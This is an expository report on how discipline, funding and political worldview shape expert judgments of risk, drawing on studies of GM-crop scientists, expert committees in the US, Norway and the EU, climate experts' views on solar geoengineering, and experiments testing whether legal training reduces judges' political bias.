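Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists, mainly ecologists, molecular biologists and plant breeders. They used Q methodology, a technique for finding groups of people whose rankings of opinions correlate. Each scientist placed 36 statements on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scale had room for only one statement at each end and six in the middle, so the scientists had to decide which ones they felt most strongly about.

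Of the 62 scientists, 57 fell into two groups. The cautious group thought the environmental effects of GM crops were unpredictable because ecosystems are complex. The favourable group thought GM crops were useful and posed no unique risks, and that regulators should judge each variety by its characteristics, regardless of how it was bred. On a scale of general attitude to GM crops from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the favourable group averaged 4.7 and the cautious group 2.7.

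The groups seldom took opposite sides on a statement. More often, one felt strongly about a matter on which the other had no firm view. They differed most on two statements, each by seven places on the scale. The first was that present knowledge is insufficient to evaluate the environmental safety of GM crops, which the cautious group ranked at 4 and the favourable group at −3. The second expressed little confidence in industry's gene technology research, and the cautious group ranked it at 3 and the favourable group at −4.

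Discipline and funding both matched the division closely. The following counts leave out one scientist whose ranking ran opposite to the rest of the cautious group's:

| Background | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biology and related fields | 8 | 22 |
| Conventional plant breeding | 4 | 2 |
| Other disciplines | 6 | 1 |
| Public funding only | 30 | 9 |
| Some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 16 |

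Kvakkestad and colleagues emphasise funding, which was significant in all three of their regressions. But they could not include ecologists in a regression on discipline, because the method breaks down when a category has nobody on one side. Their detailed counts allow a simpler comparison, among people who all worked at universities:

| University scientists | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
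| Ecologists with public funding | 12 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists with public funding | 3 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists with GM-industry funding | 1 | 5 |

Industry money made little visible difference among these molecular biologists, although six people are too few to rule one out. Among all the molecular biologists, the gap was much larger, with 15 of the 16 who had industry money favourable, compared with 7 of the 14 who did not. But the 16 included ten company employees, all favourable, and the 14 included four employees of a foundation created to be independent of industry, all cautious. As with the nuclear laboratories, the counts cannot show whether employers shaped these views or hired people who already held them. Scientists with the same kind of employer and funding still differed by discipline.

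A plausible explanation is that training gives ecologists and molecular biologists different priors about whether anyone can foresee what a new crop will do. Ecologists study whole systems outdoors, where many things interact over long periods, while molecular biologists work with cells and genes that they can largely control. These priors would be ideological only if they also varied with politics. Kvakkestad and colleagues did not ask about politics, so they could not tell whether political values had influenced who became an ecologist.

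Views of nature explained surprisingly little of the difference between the two groups. Both gave a ranking of 1 to the statement that nature has intrinsic value independent of human needs. The favourable group strongly rejected the idea that breaking species boundaries is bad whatever the risks, but the cautious group was neutral about it, so such moral objections do not seem to have driven its caution. However, the method may hide some strong feelings, because a scientist who cared deeply about nature, but even more about gaps in the evidence, would have had to rank the statement about nature nearer the middle.

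The distrust of industry research seems more political. Egalitarians in Barke and colleagues' survey tended to blame big corporations for society's problems, and a scientist who shares that view would presumably discount a company's safety data. But a scientist without that view might also discount the data after seeing evidence that company studies tend to favour company products.

### Industry authors and favourable results

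In *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011) looked for this association in 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM foods and animal feeds. Two of the researchers classified each article's conclusions as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the product. A third classified the funding and the authors' affiliations. None of the three knew the others' classifications while making their own.

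All 41 articles with at least one industry-affiliated author were favourable. Of the 53 without one, 39 were favourable, 12 unfavourable and 2 neutral. If the first set had matched the second, about 30 of the 41 would have been favourable. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Declared funding showed no such association (p = 0.631), but this part of the analysis was weak because more than half the articles declared no funding and only six had an identifiable financial conflict. Only seven of the 41 articles with an industry author declared who had paid for the work, so the researchers probably missed much of the industry's money.

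A favourable result could be correct, since studies were counted as favourable if they found no adverse effects and nothing else that reflected badly on the product. Companies may also take part mainly in studies they expect to go well, or leave disappointing ones unpublished. In either case the published record would favour industry even if every author had analysed the data honestly. Diels and colleagues mention selective involvement as one possible explanation, along with restrictions on publication and researchers' sensitivity to their employers' interests.

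None of these explanations requires a difference in political ideology, since a toxicologist at a seed company works under the same contract whatever their politics. Diels and colleagues acknowledge that personal values, such as faith in technology to solve global problems, may also influence results, but they had no data on the study authors' values. They add that government agencies and civil society organisations may prefer research that serves their own agendas. The paper's findings give a panel's organisers a reason to ask who employs the people behind a safety study, but no basis for inferring those people's politics.

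### The US National Academies' committee

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a broad review of the evidence. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale posed a different risk to human health than conventionally bred crops did, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. Its twenty members, who included molecular biologists, sociologists, lawyers and an ecologist, all approved the report. The report stated that the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its members.

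Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study*, dispute that statement. They searched published papers, members' CVs and patent records for financial interests from 2012 onwards, including patents, shares, consulting work and research funding. Six of the twenty members had at least one such interest. Five had received research money or supplies from companies, and five held or had applied for patents. Every interest they found favoured promoting GM crops. They also note that Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the academies up to $5 million, and that a Monsanto representative sat on a board that helped oversee the study.

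The academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict-of-interest policy and that Krimsky and Schwab had unfairly applied their own definition of a conflict. The academies count only current interests, and shares only if they are worth more than $10,000, while Krimsky and Schwab looked back three years and set no minimum. But Krimsky and Schwab argue that five of the six members had conflicts even by the academies' standard, because they held patents or received company money during the study. The academies keep members' disclosure forms confidential, so outsiders cannot check how they reached the opposite conclusion.

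A financial tie is weak evidence of what a scientist will conclude. One of the six, the weed scientist Carol Mallory-Smith, is on the list because the Scotts Company supported a study of GM creeping bentgrass. That study, published in 2012, reported that the grass had escaped and crossed with another species, a finding unfavourable to the industry. Many of the other members' patents belonged to universities or research foundations, although these institutions commonly share licence income with inventors.

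Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether the conflicts changed the report. They suggest that the six conflicted members may have written entire chapters, since those six provided all the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. This is somewhat overstated, because the other members included a food scientist, Bruce Hamaker, and a maize breeder, Kevin Pixley. Still, many of the people who know most about making GM crops have patents or company grants, and excluding them all would have removed much of the committee's technical knowledge. The fourteen members without an identified conflict endorsed the same safety finding, which would be surprising if money alone had produced it, though they may have deferred to their colleagues on technical questions.

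The dispute reveals little about political ideology, because Krimsky and Schwab deliberately left members' ideological and political positions out of their analysis. They say that the academies and other scientific bodies lack clear definitions of non-financial conflicts of interest. The academies' policy treats a fixed public position as a potential source of bias but not ordinarily as a conflict, although US law requires their committees to be "fairly balanced". A public-interest group did examine members' articles, press statements and advocacy, and found evidence that some had taken positions in favour of agricultural biotechnology, but such positions don't establish where a member falls on a liberal-to-conservative scale. Similar questions apply to the critics, since Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against GM crops.

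### The Norwegian committee's split

Unlike the US committee, a Norwegian committee with a similarly broad membership failed to reach a common conclusion. In November 2020 Norway's government appointed the twelve-member Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology to review the country's Gene Technology Act, which had hardly changed since 1993. Its summary, *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023), presents one set of recommendations from a majority of seven and another from a minority of four. The twelfth member, the law professor Ole Kristian Fauchald, had resigned three months earlier, after supporting the minority's proposal in trial votes.

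The dispute centred on new genomic techniques, methods such as CRISPR that can change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. The majority wanted to call changes within a species' own gene pool "precision breeding" and approve most of them more easily. The minority wanted to simplify the existing rules but keep a separate risk assessment for every modified organism. The full text, Genteknologiutvalget's *Genteknologi i en bærekraftig fremtid* (2023), sets out their positions point by point. Some of the disagreements are mainly about facts and others mainly about values:

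| Point in dispute | Majority | Minority | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an edited organism | The same as for a conventional one with the same genetic change | Does not follow from the technique or the size of the change | Facts |
| Sorting organisms by risk in advance | Largely possible, from the type of change and experience with the trait | Impossible before a risk assessment | Facts |
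| Temporary changes that offspring do not inherit | Negligible risk, so exempt them | Decide case by case | Facts and caution |
| Labels on precision-bred products | Unnecessary | Necessary, so that consumers can choose | Values |
| Public consultation before approval | Drop it for precision-bred products and field trials | Keep it | Values |
| Who regulates living GM food crops | The food authority | The environmental authorities | Both |

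More research could in principle settle the factual points but not the dispute over labelling, because someone certain that edited wheat is harmless may still think shoppers have a right to know how breeders made it.

The committee described its members' differing views of risk as an important reason for the split, but the two sides' main factual claims are compatible. If changing one letter of a plant's DNA made it far more invasive, the minority would be right that a tiny genetic change can have a large environmental effect. The majority would also be right, provided the same change was just as dangerous in a conventionally bred plant. To justify stricter rules for edited plants alone, the minority needs a further premise, such as that editing makes dangerous changes more common or causes unintended changes of its own. The whole committee partly accepted this, agreeing that different techniques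 cause different kinds of unintended change and that assessors should know which one a developer used. The majority has to assume that conventional breeding is safe enough to serve as the benchmark. The US committee avoided both assumptions in 2016 by recommending safety tests for any variety with new and potentially hazardous characteristics, however breeders had produced it.

All the committee's members wanted regulators to assess products by four ethical principles: utility, sustainability, fair distribution and transparency. They differed over what these principles required. The majority thought it ethically right to make gene technology easier to use, because existing rules were blocking products that could help the environment. The minority gave particular weight to protecting natural diversity when anyone releases a living GM organism. The two sides disagreed about inductive risk,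 since the majority was more worried about losing a useful crop and the minority about releasing a harmful one.

Members' backgrounds only partly matched the split. On the majority side, Muath Alsheikh headed research at a plant-breeding company, Trygve Brautaset was a professor of synthetic biology, and Sigrid Bratlie led gene technology projects for a business cluster and advised the Norwegian Cancer Society. The chair, Anna Wargelius, headed research at the Institute of Marine Research, which has a station that works on gene editing and farmed salmon. On the minority side, Aina Bartmann ran GMO-nettverket, a network that campaigns for GM-free food. Both law professors, Ingvild Jakobsen and Fauchald, also preferred the minority's approach. But a philosopher, a professor of medicine and a food safety researcher joined the majority, while the minority included the microbiologist Kaare Magne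 Nielsen and Fern Wickson, a professor of ocean leadership.

Some of this pattern resulted from the government's decision to appoint people with ties to business, consumers and interest groups. Alsheikh's and Bartmann's positions were predictable from their jobs, but the other members' were less so. The report does not record anyone's political views. With only twelve members, most of whom differed from one another in several ways, even a full record could not separate the effects of their politics from those of their professions.

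The members also disagreed about what kind of knowledge they needed. The minority complained that the committee had spent too much time on detailed genetics and too little on ecological and social questions. The majority replied that the two sides' views were irreconcilable and that the committee could produce useful recommendations only by dividing into two groups, as it did in autumn 2022. Similarly, Kvakkestad and colleagues had found 16 years earlier that the two groups of scientists they studied mostly felt strongly about different issues.

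Fauchald resigned after the chair expressed distrust of his work on the draft legislation. The minority wrote that it could no longer trust the chair, who by then belonged to the majority, to lead the committee. Such conflicts can turn differences of emphasis into firm disagreements, so the members may have been closer on the evidence than the final vote suggests.

Norwegian institutions that commented on the report recognised both kinds of disagreement. In *Høyringsvar frå Senter for vitskapsteori*, the University of Bergen's centre for the theory of science describes a dispute at every level, from what the technology does to which values are at stake. VKM, the independent scientific committee that assesses food and environmental risks for the Norwegian authorities, expected gene editing to become an important tool for breeders but saw a strong need to update the evidence for assessing the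 risks.

### The EU's 2026 law on gene editing

The European Union has since adopted rules that resemble the Norwegian majority's proposal. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), describes two categories of plants. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced, and the authorities will treat them like conventional plants once they have confirmed this. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the existing GM rules. The new rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force,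 which will be July 2028 at the earliest.

At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. These two traits dominated the earlier generation of GM crops and the controversy over them. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, from French and Italian scientific institutions, list exclusions from NGT-1 status among the reform's remaining limitations, along with the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

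The old division among scientists reappeared while the law was being negotiated. In late 2023 ANSES, the French agency for food and environmental safety, questioned the scientific basis of the criteria for deciding which edited plants are equivalent to conventional ones. In 2024 the GMO panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) replied that the criteria were scientifically justified, because the same types and numbers of changes arise through natural mutation and conventional breeding. Much as in Norway, the disagreement was over whether a similar genetic change is enough to establish a similar risk.

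EFSA and ANSES both advise public authorities, so their disagreement cannot be explained simply as one between public and industry scientists. Critics have long accused EFSA's panel of being too close to industry. *Conflicts of interest at the EFSA* (2013), an article by members of campaign groups, reports that 12 of the panel's 21 experts had conflicts of interest in 2010. But EFSA appoints its panels for fixed terms, so that count is poor evidence of conflicts among the scientists who answered ANSES in 2024.

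## Climate experts on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space. Its most discussed form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would involve continually releasing fine particles high in the atmosphere to imitate the volcanic eruptions that have briefly cooled the planet.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered surface temperatures by about 0.5°C in the following year, so there is little doubt about the basic cooling effect. The side effects are far less certain. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts*, list ozone loss at high latitudes, altered rainfall, and severe stress on ecosystems if the injections stopped abruptly. The oceans would also keep acidifying, because the carbon dioxide would still be there. Yet estimates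 put the direct cost at tens of billions of dollars a year, low enough for one large country to act alone.

Political values might lead an expert to either support or oppose solar geoengineering. Someone who admires markets and large engineering projects could welcome a cheap technology that makes steep emissions cuts less urgent. An egalitarian could reject it because it would let a few powerful countries control everyone's climate, or accept it because poor countries suffer most from heat. *Geoengineering and the Liberal-Conservative Divide* (2012), a blog post, describes free-market conservatives and some liberal environmentalists as both supporting research and possible use. *Not Yet Partisan* (2026), published in Policy & Politics, found that egalitarians among the American public were more supportive of research and emergency use, as were people with hierarchical views, though somewhat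 less strongly. An expert's worldview is therefore a poor guide to whether they will support geoengineering.

The evidence on experts comes from open letters and from surveys and interviews in which each person answered alone, not from sitting panels.

### The survey of 723 negotiators and scientists

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger surveyed 723 people involved in international climate policy. They came from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). About 510 belonged to national delegations at the UN climate talks, and the other 213 were scientists connected with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The survey, from about 2015, asked respondents whether geoengineering belonged in the climate negotiations, whether it deserved more research money, and whether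 they would favour using it on a large scale in an emergency, if it were already too late to avert a catastrophe by conventional means.

| Share in favour, among those with an opinion | All | Negotiators | IPCC scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include it in climate negotiations | 45% | 50% | 31% |
| Invest more in research and development | 53% | 64% | 31% |
| Use it on a large scale in an emergency | 64% | 68% | 52% |

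In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg recalls that the two researchers had expected the people most worried about climate damage, and most disillusioned with efforts to cut emissions, to be the most open to geoengineering. They found the opposite. The expected pattern appeared only when they looked at the damage respondents foresaw in their own countries.

The next table gives the main results. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the probability of support associated with one characteristic when the others are held constant. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. "Severe damage" means the respondent expected "very negative" consequences for living conditions by 2100.

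| Characteristic | Include in negotiations | More research | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects severe damage at home | +11* | +25* | +11* |
| Expects severe damage worldwide | −16* | −19* | −9 |
| One point more confidence in national emissions pledges (four-point scale) | +8* | +16* | +7 |
| IPCC scientist, not negotiator | −7 | −22* | −19* |
| Trained in natural sciences | −9* | −5 | −12* |

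Experts' support for more research fell with expected damage worldwide and rose with expected damage at home. Compared with experts who expected severe damage in neither place, those who expected it worldwide but not at home were about 19 points less likely to want more research, and those who expected it in both were about 6 points more likely.

The researchers turned to home countries only after their first expectation had failed, so the result needs some independent support. Economists' projections of each country's losses from unchecked warming by 2100 offer one check, because respondents' opinions could not have influenced them. Support for research was about 18 points higher where the projected loss was half of GDP per person than where it was zero.

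National wealth accounts for part of the difference. Experts from richer countries were less supportive of research. When Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger held national income constant, the association between severe damage at home and support for research fell from 25 points to 18. The corresponding figures for negotiations and emergency use fell to 6 and 10 points, and neither remained significant at the 5% level.

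The evidence for the home-country result is also much stronger for negotiators than for scientists, who more closely resemble the members of a typical expert panel. Negotiators who expected severe damage at home were more supportive on all three questions. IPCC scientists who expected it were 21 points more likely to favour research, but no more likely to favour negotiations or emergency use. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger attribute the weaker results to the small number of scientists and say the effects run in the same direction in both groups. That description fits emergency use less well, because the scientists' estimate based on projected losses is negative, though too imprecise to mean much.

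### What the survey can say about ideology

The questions behind these analyses cover sex, year of birth, nationality, training and employer, but not political ideology or cultural worldview, so the survey cannot show whether left-wing and right-wing experts differed. A single left–right question would in any case have been hard to interpret across 153 countries.

The home-country result can be explained simply without ideology. An expert from a country that faces ruinous heat has more to lose if the world rejects a technology that would have worked, and can reasonably accept more risk in developing it. This is a case of inductive risk in which the harm from each error depends more on geography than on political outlook.

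It is harder to explain why people who expected severe global damage were more opposed. An ideological prior could be responsible. Someone who blames climate change on corporate greed and weak governments might expect severe damage, broken pledges and misuse of the technology. But someone without those politics might think the climate is easily disturbed, and so expect great harm from both warming and further interference. Doubts about emissions pledges can also lead to opposition without an ideological prior, because governments that break them may also fail to manage a shared system for cooling the planet.

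Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger tested one such explanation, that experts extrapolate from how well governments work at each level. If so, the gap between experts' national and global perspectives should be widest in countries with effective governments. The data showed no clear pattern. However, the test used an index of each country's government effectiveness, which may differ a good deal from a respondent's own trust in governments.

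The survey also asked respondents what they wanted governments to do, but not how likely or how large they thought the harms of geoengineering would be. Even if it had measured ideology, it could have shown only how ideology related to support for the technology.

### Do specialists go easy on emissions cuts?

A frequent objection to geoengineering is moral hazard, which means making less effort to cut emissions because a fallback seems to be available. Researchers who have built careers on the technology might be especially prone to it. To look for moral hazard among experts, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz invited 883 climate researchers to take a short survey in April 2015 (*Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, 2018). They analysed the answers of 253 respondents. A quarter of these claimed a high level of expertise in radiation management, which consists mainly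 of solar geoengineering.

Respondents divided an imaginary global climate budget for the years to 2030. On average they gave 54% to cutting emissions, 28% to adaptation, 12% to removing carbon dioxide from the air and 5% to radiation management. Specialists in radiation management gave their own field 1.3 percentage points more than other respondents did, though more than a quarter of them gave it nothing. The specialists also gave about 3 points more to cutting emissions, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign of moral hazard.

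Specialists in other fields favoured their own field much more strongly. Adaptation specialists gave adaptation 13 points more than others did, mostly by giving less to emissions cuts, and specialists in emissions cuts gave their field 8 points more. These differences come from discipline, or from the interests that led people into a discipline, and a panel's organisers can predict them without knowing how anyone votes.

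Merk and colleagues largely acknowledge the result's limits. A specialist who secretly favoured a smaller climate budget could still have given emissions cuts the usual share. About half of the respondents worked at German institutions, where the main research programme exists to assess geoengineering, not develop it. Specialists also know that critics suspect them of moral hazard, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

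Specialists and other climate researchers differed more over the benefits of stratospheric aerosol injection than over its risks. Among the specialists, 27% called the benefits very large, compared with 8% of the others. But 64% of specialists and 57% of the others called the risks very large, a difference that was not significant.

Merk and colleagues also tested for the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a technology by whether one likes it. People who rely on it tend to rate technologies they like as useful and safe, and those they dislike as useless and dangerous. German lay people showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.37 between perceived risks and benefits. Among the experts, the correlation was practically zero (−0.05).

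The survey did not measure ideology, but this result bears on it. If political identity made experts generally like or dislike geoengineering, their ratings of risks and benefits should have moved in opposite directions too. However, 93% of the experts called the risks somewhat or very large, which weakens the test because so little variation in one rating makes any correlation with the other hard to see.

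### Expert surveys since 2021

For *Determining our climate policy future* (2022), Sovacool, Baum and Low questioned 74 experts in 2021 about ten ways to remove carbon dioxide and ten ways to reflect sunlight. More than 90% thought the world would need carbon removal to avoid dangerous climate change, while almost two-thirds thought it would not need solar geoengineering.

Each respondent decided what "need" and "non-dangerous" meant. Two experts could agree about the physics and still answer differently if one regarded 2°C of warming as tolerable and the other regarded 1.5°C as a disaster. Sovacool and colleagues call their study a survey rather than an expert elicitation, partly because it mixes preferences with estimates. They also set out to recruit both advocates and critics, so the two-thirds figure partly reflects whom they invited. They promised complete confidentiality and could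 not link answers to individuals, so no one can later compare the answers with respondents' politics.

*Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering* reports interviews from 2021 with 33 climate experts in the United States and 30 in India. Many did not specialise in geoengineering. Only 3% supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it, while 44% supported deploying carbon removal. Most wanted more research on both.

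In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* invited nearly 800 contributors to the latest IPCC assessment to complete an anonymous survey, and 120 replied. Dinneen and Cuff (2025) reported the results in *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100*. According to SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century*, 66% expected a country or private group to attempt large-scale solar geoengineering by 2100, and 81% wanted a new treaty to govern it. Only 21% agreed that the world should consider using it if warming were certain to pass 2°C.

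A decade earlier, 52% of the IPCC scientists with an opinion had told Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger that they would favour large-scale use in an emergency. Scientists may have become more hostile since then, but the two surveys' questions were very different. The earlier question ruled out every conventional way of averting a catastrophe, while the later one mentioned only a temperature target.

One in ten respondents to the *New Scientist* survey said they had avoided contributing to geoengineering research to protect their reputation. If sceptics and supporters feel that pressure unequally, the views of scientists who publish on the subject will not be representative of their field. A convenor who picks panel members from published authors would then reproduce that imbalance.

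None of these surveys reports its respondents' political ideology or cultural worldview. Geoengineering research therefore has no counterpart to Barke and colleagues' study of radiation scientists, which measured values and safety judgments in the same people.

### Geoengineering and the public's view of climate science

In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) studied the influence of worldview among the public through an experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Some participants read a short news article reporting a call for tighter limits on carbon emissions, while others read one describing geoengineering as a possible response to climate change. They all then judged the same scientific study of climate change.

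Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about the study's validity after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emissions limits. One explanation, from cultural cognition theory, is that emissions limits imply that industry needs restraint, while geoengineering implies that human ingenuity can help, so people who admire industry had less reason to resist the evidence after reading about geoengineering. Merk and colleagues note that the article on geoengineering increased how serious readers thought climate change was, so it did not make them complacent.

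In that experiment, "geoengineering" included more than solar geoengineering. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, points out that the paper pictured both a machine for capturing carbon dioxide from the air and a vessel for reflecting sunlight. Experts judge these technologies very differently, and the experiment cannot show which of them softened the disagreement.

Other research on the American public is mixed. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Political ideology and views toward solar geoengineering in the United States*, found less political polarisation over the technology's risks and effectiveness among voters who were more familiar with it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment in which party loyalty affected people's views more than the researchers' presentation of the technology did.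 Magistro and colleagues' finding may not apply to experts, despite their familiarity with the subject, because the voters who chose to learn about the technology may have been less partisan to begin with.

Geoengineering could hardly affect experts as it affected Kahan's participants, because few experts reject climate science. Nearly all of Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's respondents expected climate change to worsen living conditions worldwide. They disagreed about geoengineering, and those most alarmed by climate change supported it least. An organiser who assumed that experts divide as the public does might look for climate sceptics to balance a geoengineering panel, and would miss this disagreement.

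### The rival letters

Scientists and other scholars have set out that division in two open letters. The first, launched in 2022, calls for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. It argues that a few powerful countries might act against the wishes of the majority, and that deployment "cannot be governed globally in a fair, inclusive, and effective manner". Under the proposal, governments would also ban outdoor experiments and refuse to fund research, according to a reply by Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024), *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering*.

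The second letter, Climate Intervention Research Letter's *Letter of support for research on atmospheric aerosols* (2023), calls for more research into whether reflecting sunlight could reduce climate risks and what new risks it would create. Its organisers say that legal, ethical and political questions, which the letter does not address, would need work before any decision to use the technology. The 98 signatories did not endorse deployment (CICOES, *Global Experts Urge Increased Research Into Geoengineering*). According to CICOES's *Efforts to Block Sunlight Get Boost from Prominent Scientists* (2023), they thought the physical uncertainties were still too large to support it.

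Both sides therefore oppose using the technology now and regard its physical effects as uncertain, but they differ on what would change their minds. If research showed that the particles were harmless, the research letter's main objection to deployment would disappear, but the non-use letter's central objection would remain, because a few powerful states could still control the technology.

Whether governments can be trusted with the technology is partly a factual question, because it depends on whether a country would act alone and whether others could stop it. There is almost no track record, so experts have to rely heavily on their priors about states and companies. In 2022 the American startup Make Sunsets began releasing balloons carrying aerosols, and the Mexican government later effectively shut the venture down. One expert could take this as evidence that governments can enforce limits,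 and another as evidence that private companies will not wait for rules. What counts as "fair" or "inclusive" control is a question of values, which no record of past behaviour could settle.

The legal scholar Gareth Davies (2026) argues in *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering* that concern about the kind of society geoengineering would preserve explains opposition to research better than fears about safety or governance do. Davies describes critics who see climate change as a product of capitalism and fear that a successful technical fix would remove the pressure for deeper change. Evidence that geoengineering works would give these critics a reason to oppose it more strongly.

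This is the most direct claim that ideology divides experts on geoengineering, but it is an interpretation of their arguments, not a measurement of their values. The organisers of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign give a different account. Their *Who opposes solar geoengineering* identifies eight recurring reasons for opposition and reports that academic critics often stress governability, geopolitical risk and the hubris of trying to engineer the climate. The organisers have an interest in presenting their own side as well reasoned, and stated reasons are weak evidence about motives.

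More than 600 academics had signed the non-use letter by January 2026, compared with 98 for the research letter. These counts don't measure expert opinion, because people chose whether to sign either letter, and the non-use letter had been open for four years to scholars in a wide range of disciplines.

*Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research* (Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues, 2023) examined the reasoning of ten scholars from both sides of the debate over this research. Each scholar rated the direction and strength of 61 possible causal links, such as whether more field research makes deployment more likely or whether democratic control makes decisions more careful. The researchers mapped each scholar's reasoning from the ratings and calculated whether, according to that reasoning, more research would raise or lower the overall risk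 to society.

Seven of the ten scholars supported laboratory research and four supported small outdoor experiments. Some opposed even laboratory work although they believed that emissions cuts and carbon removal could not keep warming below 2°C, so their opposition did not come from confidence in the alternatives. Every scholar's map agreed with their stated position on research, but this agreement is less impressive because the scholars could revise their maps in an interview that drew attention to inconsistencies.

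The interviews revealed more about where people differed. Several opponents of outdoor experiments agreed that science needed the experiments but wanted international control and funding first. One supporter said that waiting for democratic control would mean never using the technology, even if it proved safe and effective. They differ in what they expect from international politics, but a panel that asked them only whether experiments should go ahead would record a disagreement about geoengineering.

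## Two experiments on whether professional training prevents political bias

The surveys of radiation scientists and climate experts could not show why respondents disagreed, because the respondents had read different studies and worked in different places. Two projects narrowed the possible explanations, one by giving judges and lawyers identical legal problems and the other by giving teams of social scientists identical data. Neither studied a sitting panel or asked specialists to assess a technology in their own field, so the results apply to risk panels only by analogy.

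### Judges and lawyers with the same cases

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether legal training stops people from interpreting a law to suit their politics. Their American participants were 800 members of the public, 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers and 284 students from four law schools. All of them imagined they were judges ruling on two cases.

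In the first case, a group had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, where the law prohibited depositing "junk" or "other debris". Half the participants read that the group were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers who would drink the water while building a border fence. The group's identity doesn't affect whether a reusable container is debris, but it does affect which political side would welcome a ruling against the group.

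In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, warning it that a job applicant belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate. In one version the centre offered information about abortion, and in the other it counselled women on alternatives. The officer claimed not to know that the leak was illegal. The law punished officials who "knowingly" violated it, and participants had to decide whether the officer's ignorance was a defence.

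Members of the public ruled differently depending on who was involved. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The legally relevant facts were the same in both versions, so different priors cannot easily explain this reversal, and it is good evidence of motivated reasoning.

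The lawyers showed no such reversal. Among hierarchical individualists, 40% ruled against the aid workers and 33% against the construction workers, compared with 33% and 25% of egalitarian communitarians. Both groups of judges were also slightly more likely to rule against the aid workers. Clear majorities of judges and lawyers agreed that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read.

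Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their worldview. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A negative figure means people leaned slightly against their own side.

| Group | Water containers | Police officer | Average | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 | 16 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 8 | 15 | 12 | ±14 |
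| Lawyers | −1 | 5 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −6 | −5 | −5 | ±12 |

The judges were clearly less biased than the public, but the study cannot show that they were unbiased. Given the margins of error, the judges could have a bias of up to 7 points and the lawyers one of up to 16. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the judges' result is twenty times as probable with no bias as with a bias of 10 points, but less than three times as probable with no bias as with a bias of 5 points. The lawyers' result fits no bias and a bias of 5 points equally well. The students' result is even less certain, since it is compatible both with no bias and with as much bias as the public showed.

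General reasoning ability is unlikely to explain the judges' resistance. Judges do better than the public on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but the high scorers in Kahan's 2013 study were the most politically biased. Kahan and colleagues instead credit "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for a skill that comes with practice. A lawyer who has seen many disputes over the word "knowingly" notices the features that usually settle them, much as a doctor recognises a disease from a group of symptoms.

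The students, who were partly trained, fell between the public and the lawyers, as this explanation predicts. But the researchers did not follow the same people through their careers, and judges also differ from students in age and in having been selected for the bench. The judges had volunteered for what they knew was a study of legal reasoning, so they may have taken more care than on an ordinary working day.

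### Judges' views on risks outside the law

The same participants rated how seriously various things, including nuclear power and global warming, threatened human health, safety or prosperity. Judges and lawyers divided by worldview much as the public did, and legal experience did not appear to reduce the division. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects people from political bias only while they are doing the kind of work they trained for.

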